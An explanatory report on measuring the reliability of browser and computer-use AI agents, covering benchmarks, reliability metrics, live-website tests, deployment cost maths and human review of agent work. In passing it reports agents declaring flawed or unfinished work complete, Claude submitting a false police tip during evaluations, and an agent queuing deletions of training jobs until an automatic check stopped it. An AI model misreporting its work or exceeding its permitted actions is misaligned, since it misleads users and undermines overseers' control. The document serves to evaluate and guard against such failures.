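Many requests have more than one reasonable meaning. One OSWorld task is "Make Times New Roman the default Font." GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the grader checked for a change to the default for all future documents. Another task is to add a "note" to a slide, which could mean a comment or a speaker's note. An agent that interprets such a request differently from run to run will look unreliable even if it carries out each interpretation perfectly.

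To measure this effect, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model rewrite each request to state what the grader would check. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten requests by hand, 20 because the new wording made the task impossible and 5 because it gave away the answer.

They also tried two kinds of retry with the original wording, allowing up to five retries per run. In one, the agent learned only that it had failed, while in the other, a model playing the user explained what was wrong. The researchers told this model not to give step-by-step instructions, but its feedback could still include the fix, such as which setting to change. Each cell again shows the success rate followed by pass^3.

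| Model | Original request | Clearer request | Retry, told only that it failed | Retry with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude were slightly more reliable with one attempt at a clearer request than with up to six attempts at the original. Kimi gained far more from retries than from clearer wording, so vague requests were not its main problem. All three models did best with an explanation, and Kimi, initially the weakest, matched GPT-5.

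These gains are larger than a real user should expect, because the rewritten requests and the explanations both drew on knowledge of the grader. Some of these changes made up for errors in the grader rather than in the agent. In one task, the user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grader accepted only a list of three. When the request was rewritten to ask for three, the agents' successes in three runs rose from zero to three. In another task, the user asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off the matching setting but failed because the grader checked a different one.

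The retries also depended on the agent being told truthfully after each failure that it had failed, which usually doesn't happen in real work. A person using an agent would have to check the result to tell it that, and an undetected error would never trigger a retry.

### Plans that come from experience

An agent's results can also vary because it tries a different approach each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore had a model study the successful and failed runs of each task and write a plan with a list of what to do and avoid. The agent then tried the task again using the plan, and the model revised the plan after another set of runs.

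GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% with the clearer requests to 61.8% with the first plan and 65.1% with the revised one. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then slipped to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers think Claude did worse because it often solves tasks by writing code. Much of what the code does never appears on the screen, so the model reviewing the runs may have missed it and given incomplete advice.

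A plan based on past runs helped GPT-5 more than the untested plans helped the small models, although the models and the wording of the requests also differed. The method suits often-repeated tasks because it needs several runs of the same task and a reliable record of which runs succeeded.

### A steady average in GameWorld

GameWorld's result appears more reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues ran all 170 game tasks ten times with the two Qwen models, using both raw controls and named moves, and the overall scores barely changed between runs.

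| Model and controls | Success rate over ten reruns | Tasks on which two runs would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, raw controls | 12.7% ± 1.2 | 4.9% |
| Smaller, named moves | 12.5% ± 1.3 | 5.7% |
| Larger, raw controls | 13.8% ± 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Larger, named moves | 13.6% ± 1.4 | 6.7% |

The ± figure is the standard deviation between reruns. Unlike the standard error across tasks, it does not include variation from the choice of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably take the small values as evidence that the benchmark gives reproducible scores, but a steady average can hide very unsteady results on individual tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 170 tasks, its result on any one task would be unpredictable, but its overall score would average 50% with a standard deviation of only 3.8 points, because the lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out.

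The spread does contain some information about individual tasks, and it is possible to work it out. Suppose the agent solves a task with probability p, and the results are independent. The variance of the overall score is then

(standard deviation)² = average of p(1 − p) ÷ number of tasks

For the smaller model with raw controls, the average of p(1 − p) is 170 × 0.012², or about 0.024. One run of a task succeeds and another fails with probability 2p(1 − p), so two runs disagree on about 5% of the tasks, or eight out of 170. If every task had the same 12.7% chance of success, they would disagree on 22%, and the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.2.

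The same arithmetic gives a pass^2 of about 10.3%, which is the success rate minus the average of p(1 − p). In a typical run, this agent solves about 22 tasks, and it would solve 17 or 18 of them again in the next run. It fails most of the other 148 tasks every time.

Ten reruns give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Across all four rows, the average disagreement is a little under 5%, but the data are consistent with anything from 3% to 8%. If something such as a slow server affected many tasks in the same run, it would have widened the spread, and the true disagreement would be lower than this estimate.

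The OSWorld agents were much less steady. GPT-5's success rate and pass^3 imply that two of its runs had different outcomes on 12% to 24% of the tasks. GPT-5 solves far more tasks than the Qwen models do in GameWorld, so there are more tasks it could solve in one run and fail in another. But the Qwen models' low ability does not fully explain the difference, since OpenCUA solved only 22.6% of the OSWorld tasks and its runs still had different outcomes on 10% to 20% of them. GameWorld's restarts within a run may also make its results steadier by evening out some of the luck.

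Most of the variation in GameWorld came from a few games, including Wordle, Hextris (a falling-block puzzle) and World's Hardest Game 2 (a maze with moving enemies). Ouyang and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between agents without reruns. In their main results, Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.6 points, or one task. If those models vary as much as the Qwen models do, another run could easily change the order.

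### Measuring reliability apart from success

Pass^k can rise because an agent has become more capable or more consistent. The framework by Rabanser and colleagues tries to separate the two, using twelve measures across its four parts.

| Part | What the measures capture | How the researchers obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the result, the kinds of action, their order and the cost stay the same | Run each task five times |
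| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Add faults, rename fields and write five paraphrases of each request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Have a model judge read the record |

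The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety stays separate because an average would hide a disaster that happens once in 100 runs.

The researchers applied these measures to 15 models on two tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench, the test that introduced pass^k, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Neither test involves clicking through pages as WebGames does, so the results may not apply fully to browsing agents.

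The measure of consistent results is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail. The version of February 2026 contained an error that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so outcome-consistency figures quoted from that version are too low. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, uses the corrected formula. The researchers also closed three routes by which agents could reach the GAIA answers or recognize the test, including copies of the answers on public websites. An agent that looks up an answer will tend to be right every time, which could make it appear both capable and consistent.

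An agent that always fails counts as consistent, so this measure alone is of little use to a buyer. On *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of Princeton University's dashboard, the agent with the lowest success rate (12.9%) has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has a success rate of 79.2%. By this formula, the Qwen agents in GameWorld would score about 0.9.

The dashboard gives these figures for some of the newer models and their predecessors. The Google results come from Princeton University's *Provider*, and the OpenAI results come from the university's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

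| Model and test | Success rate | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
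| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The dashboard has no results for GPT-6 or any later model. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so a difference of a few hundredths may also mean very little.

### Has reliability fallen behind?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than capability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced, although they answered more questions correctly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways and do not always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

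The conclusion depends partly on the scales used. Robustness is already close to its maximum for most models, so improving it further can raise the overall score only slightly. A gain of 0.08 in reliability is also hard to compare with a gain of 19 points in the success rate.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, outcome consistency on τ-bench rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. The success rate and outcome consistency together determine pass^2, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed, which rose from a little over half to nearly three-quarters. A person who delegates the same task twice would notice a large improvement, although most of it counts as capability under the framework.

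The range of possible outcome consistency also narrows as an agent's success rate approaches 100%. An agent with a success rate of 80% could have a consistency as low as 0.36, if it solved every task four times in five. At 95%, the lowest possible value is 0.81, and at 100% it is 1. Consistency is therefore most useful to a buyer when agents succeed often but still fail regularly.

The results on predictability are more worrying, because they concern whether an agent can warn its user about a likely mistake. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration has improved in recent models, but even a perfectly calibrated agent may give its user no idea which results to check. For example, an agent that succeeds in 80% of all tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 80% confidence every time.

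The framework measures this second ability, called discrimination, by pairing successful tasks with failed ones and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.52 on τ-bench and 0.57 on GAIA, so its stated confidence is almost useless for finding its errors.

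Most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but some had more trouble with reworded requests. When the researchers paraphrased the requests on τ-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 82% to about 69%, while GPT-5.5's did not fall. Together with the OSWorld experiments, this suggests that the wording of a request can affect reliability as much as anything in the agent's surroundings.

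The safety scores combine how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is, which is partly why they look high. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of the τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Across all the models, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

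## How well scores carry over to real websites

A high score on small challenges matters to a buyer only if it helps to predict success on real websites. It could do so if the same agents rank highest on both kinds of test. A buyer could then use the small challenges, which are cheaper to run, to choose between agents, even if every agent does worse on real sites. Training could also provide evidence, because an agent that gets better at real websites after practising on small challenges must be using some of the same skills.

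### Do the rankings agree?

No one seems to have published a correlation between WebGames scores and scores on any live-website test, and there are too few scores to calculate one. The newest WebGames results date from 2025, and the main live-website studies of 2026 tested other models.

Some newer tests were run on the same models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played Huang and colleagues' browser-game levels and attempted two sets of tasks on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday tasks such as ordering food or applying for a job. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has longer tasks that span several sites.

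| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Game levels, passed within five attempts | 67% | 63% |
| Odysseys, every requirement met | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| ClawBench, task completed | 6.5% | 33.3% |

The two models are close on the games and on Odysseys but far apart on ClawBench. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show a similar pattern. They finished one task apart in GameWorld but scored 19.0% and 33.3%, respectively, on ClawBench. A handful of models is far too few to establish a correlation, but neither gap appears in the game scores.

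The Odysseys scores would not have predicted GPT-5.4's result on ClawBench either, although both tests use live websites. The harness may be part of the reason. Odysseys ran each model with its own recommended settings for computer use. ClawBench ran every model in the same harness, OpenClaw, where GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and quit in 85 of its 153 runs. A convincing study of whether rankings carry over would need to test at least a dozen agents, keeping each agent's harness the same on the small challenges and the live sites.

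Scores on simulated websites have carried over to real sites better than scores on games, since the WebShop agents did about as well on Amazon and eBay as in the simulated shop. But those agents were shopping in both places, so the result is weak evidence that skill at puzzles or sliders carries over to shopping.

### An agent trained on games and websites

ByteDance trained its agent UI-TARS-2 on games as well as websites. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company started several training runs from the same model, each on a different kind of work. All of them used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well. One version played small browser games, with rewards from scripts that read the score, level and remaining lives. Another looked up answers to difficult questions, and a third practised tasks from 690 ordinary websites.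 ByteDance then merged the specialists by averaging their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

θ(merged) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the parameters of the specialists, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1.

Training raised the agent's average score on 15 games from ByteDance's own collection from 44.3 to 59.8, where 100 is the human level. The agent also did fairly well on some games from a separate benchmark. It scored 1,783 points in Super Mario Bros., compared with 1,955 for OpenAI's o3, and came close to o3 in the game 2048, although that game was also in ByteDance's collection. In Tetris, it scored about half as much as o3. There are no scores for these games from before the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of this skill came from practice on other games.

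The agent's scores outside games also rose, from 83.7% to 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone apps. ByteDance attributes the last two gains to transfer from browser tasks, because most of the non-game training took place in a browser. Although all three scores increased, none of the gains is statistically significant on its own in an unpaired comparison.

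These results do not show whether training on games improved performance on websites. ByteDance could have checked by testing the game specialist on websites, or by merging the other specialists without it. The merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each area, which suggests that any benefit was small, since a large one should have put it ahead of the website specialist. But averaging the specialists may have weakened each skill slightly, which could hide a modest gain.

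Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested transfer from small tasks to live sites more directly by training an agent on single skills. After this training, the agent's score on Online-Mind2Web fell by about half.

### Why a failure predicts more than a pass

Even without a known correlation between scores and performance on real websites, small challenges are useful in the same way as unit tests. If an agent fails at an interaction, it will probably fail wherever a website depends on that interaction, but passing every challenge does not show that it can combine those skills in a long task.

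Failure on a benchmark page predicts failure on a real website if two conditions hold. The model must run in the same harness, since another harness may supply the missing tool. The website must also offer no other way to do the task, such as a box for typing a price next to the price slider. When both conditions hold, reliable failure on one small page is enough to rule out a whole class of tasks.

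A reimbursement task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, shows why passing a web game is weak evidence that an agent will succeed on real websites. The agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned web portal. It must follow a guide to the company's rules, take the amounts from receipts in an email account, and match them with bank records. The form also requires employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

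An agent could pass a separate test of each action in this task, almost all of which are clicks or typing, and still submit the wrong claim because it never went back to the inbox. *OSWorld 2.0* found that this kind of failure was typical. Agents generally operated the interface well, but they lost track of conditions in the request, missed information that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking, and left out the final check. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of their activity.

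A set of small challenges could test some of these abilities separately, for instance with a page that changes after the agent has read it. But such a test would not show whether the agent remembers to check for changes when it has many other things to do.

### Office work in a real web application

The best agents scored 98% in the December 2026 office test by Artificial Analysis, which is good evidence that basic control now works on at least one real website. Each of the 52 tasks came with a short brief and one or more files in a real OneDrive folder. Much of the Office interface is a canvas, so the agent had to read spreadsheet cells from an image. Agents had 120 turns and up to two hours for most tasks.

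Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving. Agents usually lost points because they misread the screen. An agent might, for example, read a 3 as an 8 and then type the 8 correctly. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that reading errors accounted for between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points.

Agents rarely reported these errors. Of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the agent reporting the work as done, without mentioning any limitation. The 400 exclude every perfect attempt, so 87% is not the chance that a given file contains a hidden mistake. Agents had instructions to finish once they believed the work was complete, so most had probably not noticed the error.

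For four models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Artificial Analysis's conclusion that retries are of little use is fair for those items, but the remaining losses were on items that the same model got right at least once. A user could therefore find some of the errors by comparing two versions of a file, but not errors that appear in both.

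Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same files with tools for running code and no browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher and cost much less. An attempt cost $0.087 instead of $0.17 with Terra, and $0.94 instead of $2.90 with Opus. On a set of 25 longer banking tasks, using code was about 80% cheaper for Terra and about 90% cheaper for GPT-6 Luna. For work that consists of editing files, an agent that runs code may be a better choice than one that uses a browser.

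Office for the web is a real product, but it puts unusually few obstacles in an agent's way. It doesn't try to block automated visitors or sell them anything, and the agent can usually correct a mistake before it finishes. Many errands take place on sites that try to keep bots out, promote products, and make mistakes harder to correct.

### Everyday tasks on live sites

ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live websites. Participants suggested tasks for sites they used regularly, and a person completed each one to confirm it was possible. Unlike most earlier live-website tests, ClawBench focuses on tasks that change something, such as making a reservation or submitting an application.

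Testing such tasks on real sites would normally create unwanted orders. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by blocking the request that would make an action final, such as the one that places an order. They identify this request during the human run. When an agent's browser tries to send it, the software records its contents and stops it from reaching the website. A model judge then compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the human run.

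In the original trial, published in April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3%, or 51 tasks. Qwen 3.5 scored 26.1% and GLM-5 scored 24.2%. On 68 of the tasks, all eight models failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but its total shows no sign that it favoured its own runs, since human reviewers passed slightly more of them (34.6%).

Agents failed for several reasons that small challenges rarely test. Some sites blocked them with human-verification tests. Others rejected the agents' input, and the agents kept trying. Claude's failed runs had a median of 120 tool calls, nearly twice as many as its successful ones.

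Many runs also failed because the model reached the final confirmation step but didn't submit anything. These runs made up a large share of failures for six of the eight models. This may partly reflect caution. Many users want a product to ask for approval before spending money, but in ClawBench nobody can approve the order, so the run fails.

In other cases, the agent wrongly treated the task as finished. An example appears in 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), a Chinese news article about the benchmark. GPT-5.4 had to order a Big Mac and 20 chicken nuggets on the delivery site DoorDash. It added the burger to the basket, declared that both items were correct, and stopped without placing the order.

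The best score in that September 2026 article is still 33%, but the article describes the April trial. The models in that trial are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. It is hard to guess how much better, because sites that block automated browsers may still stop a more capable model.

### Longer tasks

The 200 tasks in Odysseys test whether agents can keep track of a long request. Jang and colleagues asked 248 people in the US and UK to label tasks in their browsing histories, then combined related tasks into longer requests and added others written by the researchers or a language model. The average request is 272 words long. One of the hardest is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, and places to stay and eat. The tasks mostly involve finding and comparing information, and Jang and colleagues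 removed those that required a login.

Each task has about six requirements, and a model judge checks them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the April 2026 trial, met an average of 68.9% of the requirements and met all of them in 44.5% of tasks. Multiplying the success rates of small steps worked on MiniWeb, but here it would have predicted that the model completed only about 10% of tasks, because it assumes that each requirement is met independently. The failures must instead have been concentrated in certain tasks.

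The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are longer still, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. They combine desktop programs with 31 websites that the testers host themselves, including imitations of email, banking and team chat.

In June 2026, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and completed 20.6% of the tasks. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, which works out to about 43% on the tasks it failed. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task.

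Newer models have done considerably better, according to Steel.dev. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, but Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0% on the August version of the benchmark. In a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% with the same 500-step limit that Opus 4.8 had in June.

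OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev's notes, both figures are partial scores on a subset of the tasks, not success rates. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full, so the same agent can look much stronger on one site than on the other.

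### Why the scores range from 21% to 98%

The table shows the best agent in each study, with the later Fable 5.1 result for comparison.

| Test | Date of result | Completed in full | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Artificial Analysis) | December 2026 | – | 98% |
| Odysseys | April 2026 | 44.5% | 68.9% |
| ClawBench | April 2026 | 33.3% | – |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
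| *OSWorld 2.0*, modified tasks and grading | Later in 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Part of the range comes from grading. The 98% for office work is an average of partial scores, so it should be compared with the last column, where the gap is much smaller. The success rate also depends on the judge. When Jang and colleagues graded the same Opus 4.6 runs with the judge from Online-Mind2Web, it was 37.0% instead of 44.5%. In an earlier check, that judge had rejected about three in ten runs that humans labeled successful.

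The age of the models explains another part of the difference. The office study tested models from late 2026, while the live-website results come from the spring. The best scores on *OSWorld 2.0* rose by at least half within months, although changes in the tasks and grading make the exact gain uncertain.

Scores vary widely between tests even for the same model, so differences in model age can't be the only cause. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web in OpenAI's own test, 33.5% on Odysseys and 6.5% on ClawBench. All three benchmarks use live websites, so a claim that an agent "works on real websites" means little without a description of the tasks.

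Task length probably explains some of these differences. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks of the original OSWorld but 20.6% on those of *OSWorld 2.0*. The top score on the original test was 90.2% in August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), so that test is close to saturation. Within *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Every model in the comparison scored zero on tasks that take more than 163 minutes. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also failed most of the shorter tasks. Those tasks still depend on scattered or changing information, which the original OSWorld seldom included.

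On ClawBench, the behaviour of the websites probably affects scores more than the length of the tasks does. Many of the tasks would take a person only a few minutes, but the agent has to get past security checks, satisfy each form's rules and commit to a final action. Working on an office document involves none of these obstacles. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so nobody can say exactly how many points each accounts for.

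Newer models have not closed the gap between test scores and real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though the six included the two models with the highest scores on its index of general capability. The tasks were general work and did not test browsing specifically.

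### What live testing can cost

A test on real websites can affect people who never agreed to take part. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real sites during evaluations and internal use, including submitting a false tip to the police. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

ClawBench's request blocking might not prevent an incident like this. It worked in all 153 human runs, but it stops only the request that the testers identified in advance for each task. If an agent submits a form on an unrelated site, the form goes through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also left out tasks with several irreversible steps or with payments that they could not safely intercept, so the benchmark omits some of the tasks in which a mistake would do the most harm.

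Hosted copies let testers look for harmful behaviour without endangering outsiders. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site but included a file that contained a secret access key. On a live system, the leaked key could have given a stranger access to someone's account. In another task, the agent had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

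Live tests are also expensive to repeat. Zhang and colleagues say that cost limited them to one run per model on each task, so their results do not measure reliability.

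## Using the results to decide where to deploy an agent

Whether to use an agent for a particular errand depends on the value of the errand and the harm a mistake would do, as well as on the agent's success rate. A simple expected-value calculation combines all three.

### The expected value of a task

The calculation needs these inputs:

- p, the probability that the agent succeeds at this particular task
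- V, the value of a success
- c, the running cost of an attempt
- s, the share of errors that are silent
- R, the cost of a failure that the agent reports
- S, the cost of a silent error
- m, the cost of having a person review the result
- r, the share of silent errors that the review catches

Without a review, the expected result of one task is

pV − c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s)R + sS]

As an illustration, suppose a success is worth $4, which is 12 minutes of work at $20 an hour. An attempt costs $0.20, the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, and 87% of the errors are silent. A reported failure costs $4 and a silent one costs $100. The expected result is

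0.95 × $4 − $0.20 − 0.05 × (0.13 × $4 + 0.87 × $100) ≈ −$0.78

An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 loses money here. Its successes bring in an average of $3.80 per task, but its errors cost an average of $4.38 per task, nearly all of it from silent errors.

Now suppose a person reviews every result for $1 and catches 90% of the silent errors, reducing the cost of each one caught to $4. The average cost of a silent error falls from $100 to $13.60 (0.9 × $4 + 0.1 × $100). After paying for the review, the expected gain is about $1.98.

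Two of these invented inputs have some basis in test results. The 87% comes from Artificial Analysis's office test, where the agent reported the work as done in 349 of 400 flawed attempts. The running cost is close to that of Vardanyan's agent, which cost about $0.15 to run on a WebGames challenge that involves finding the cheapest products in a shop. Long tasks can cost far more, as the $72 attempts in *OSWorld 2.0* show.

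### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.78 | +$1.98 |
| Running cost falls to $0.10 | −$0.68 | +$2.08 |
| Reported failure costs $2 | −$0.76 | +$2.07 |
| Half as many errors are silent (43.5%) | +$1.31 | +$2.19 |
| Error rate falls to 2.5% | +$1.51 | +$2.39 |
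| Silent error costs $10 | +$3.14 | +$2.37 |
| Silent error costs $1,000 | −$39.93 | −$1.93 |

The cost of a silent error matters most because it varies so much between tasks. A wrong item in a shopping basket may cost a few dollars to put right, while a payment to the wrong account may cost thousands. At $10 per silent error, the agent is worth using without a review, and paying $1 to check each result reduces the gain. At $1,000, the agent isn't worth using even with a review that catches 90% of the errors.

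Small differences in the error rate can also change the decision. Without a review, the deployment in the example breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2%, so an agent with a 96% success rate makes a small profit and one with 95% makes a loss. Most benchmarks available to buyers are too small to distinguish 95% from 96%, and they measure other tasks.

### What reviewers catch

A 90% catch rate is optimistic. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a browsing agent, two-thirds of which were wrong. The participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the differences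 between displays are uncertain.

Judging a wrong answer took about five to nine minutes on average, including time spent thinking aloud and writing down reasons. At $20 an hour, an eight-minute review costs about $2.70. If it catches 65% of silent errors, the expected result in the example is about −$0.75, almost the same as with no review. A $1 review breaks even if it catches about 43% of them.

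Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people used the agent to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed. The researchers then built a new interface that listed requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

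A larger study of coding also found that people missed errors while feeling confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal, although the instructions stated that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of these faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

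Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Seeing an obvious failure made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults in tasks straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small, but the result is a bad sign for routine review, where a person may see 19 good results for every bad one.

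### How much testing a claim needs

The success probability in the calculation has to come from repeated runs of the task in question. If the agent fails with probability q each time and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, or about 475 runs in total if one fails. Showing that the error rate is below the example's break-even rate of 4.2% takes only about 72 runs without a failure, which would cost about $14 at $0.20 each.

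Even a perfect score on one pass through the 51 original WebGames challenges cannot show that an agent's failure rate is under 1%. It puts an upper bound of about 6% on the average failure rate across challenges of that kind. Each challenge was run only once, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95% for that challenge.

The tester also has to check which runs succeeded, because relying on the agent's own reports would count silent errors as clean runs. If the check finds only 65% of failures, the tester needs about 460 apparently clean runs to support the 1% claim. Reviewing 300 results by hand at eight minutes each would take 40 hours, so a large test is practical mainly where a program can check the outcome.

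Test runs also need to resemble future use. A tester who books the same hotel for the same night 300 times learns little about other dates and nothing about how the agent will perform after a site redesign. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, even cosmetic changes to a desktop made Claude less reliable. Varying the dates, amounts and times of day makes the test more useful, although the bound then applies to the average across those conditions.

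Usage limits can also slow testing. Google's help page for Chrome's built-in agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists a limit of 20 requests a day on one plan and 200 on a more expensive one. Three hundred runs would take 15 days on the first plan and two days on the second.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

If a website offers an application programming interface (API), a direct connection for software, an agent can often avoid the browser. Code was cheaper and slightly more accurate in the office test by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also advises using a connected app when it can complete the task directly.

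Many sites offer no such connection. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals among the tools that Claude can reach only through the browser. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* notes that even a site with tools for agents may not have one for every task. An agent can also do damage faster with code than by clicking. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips, but an automatic check stopped it.

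A narrow scope limits the damage an agent can do, whichever route it uses. Vardanyan recommends separate agents for separate jobs. One that only summarizes pages needs no tools for clicking or typing, and one that copies customer records needs access to only two sites. The harness enforces the list of permitted sites in code, so neither a mistake by the model nor a hidden instruction can send the agent elsewhere. It can also remove private messages from a page before the model reads it, and block buttons whose labels contain risky keywords until the user confirms.

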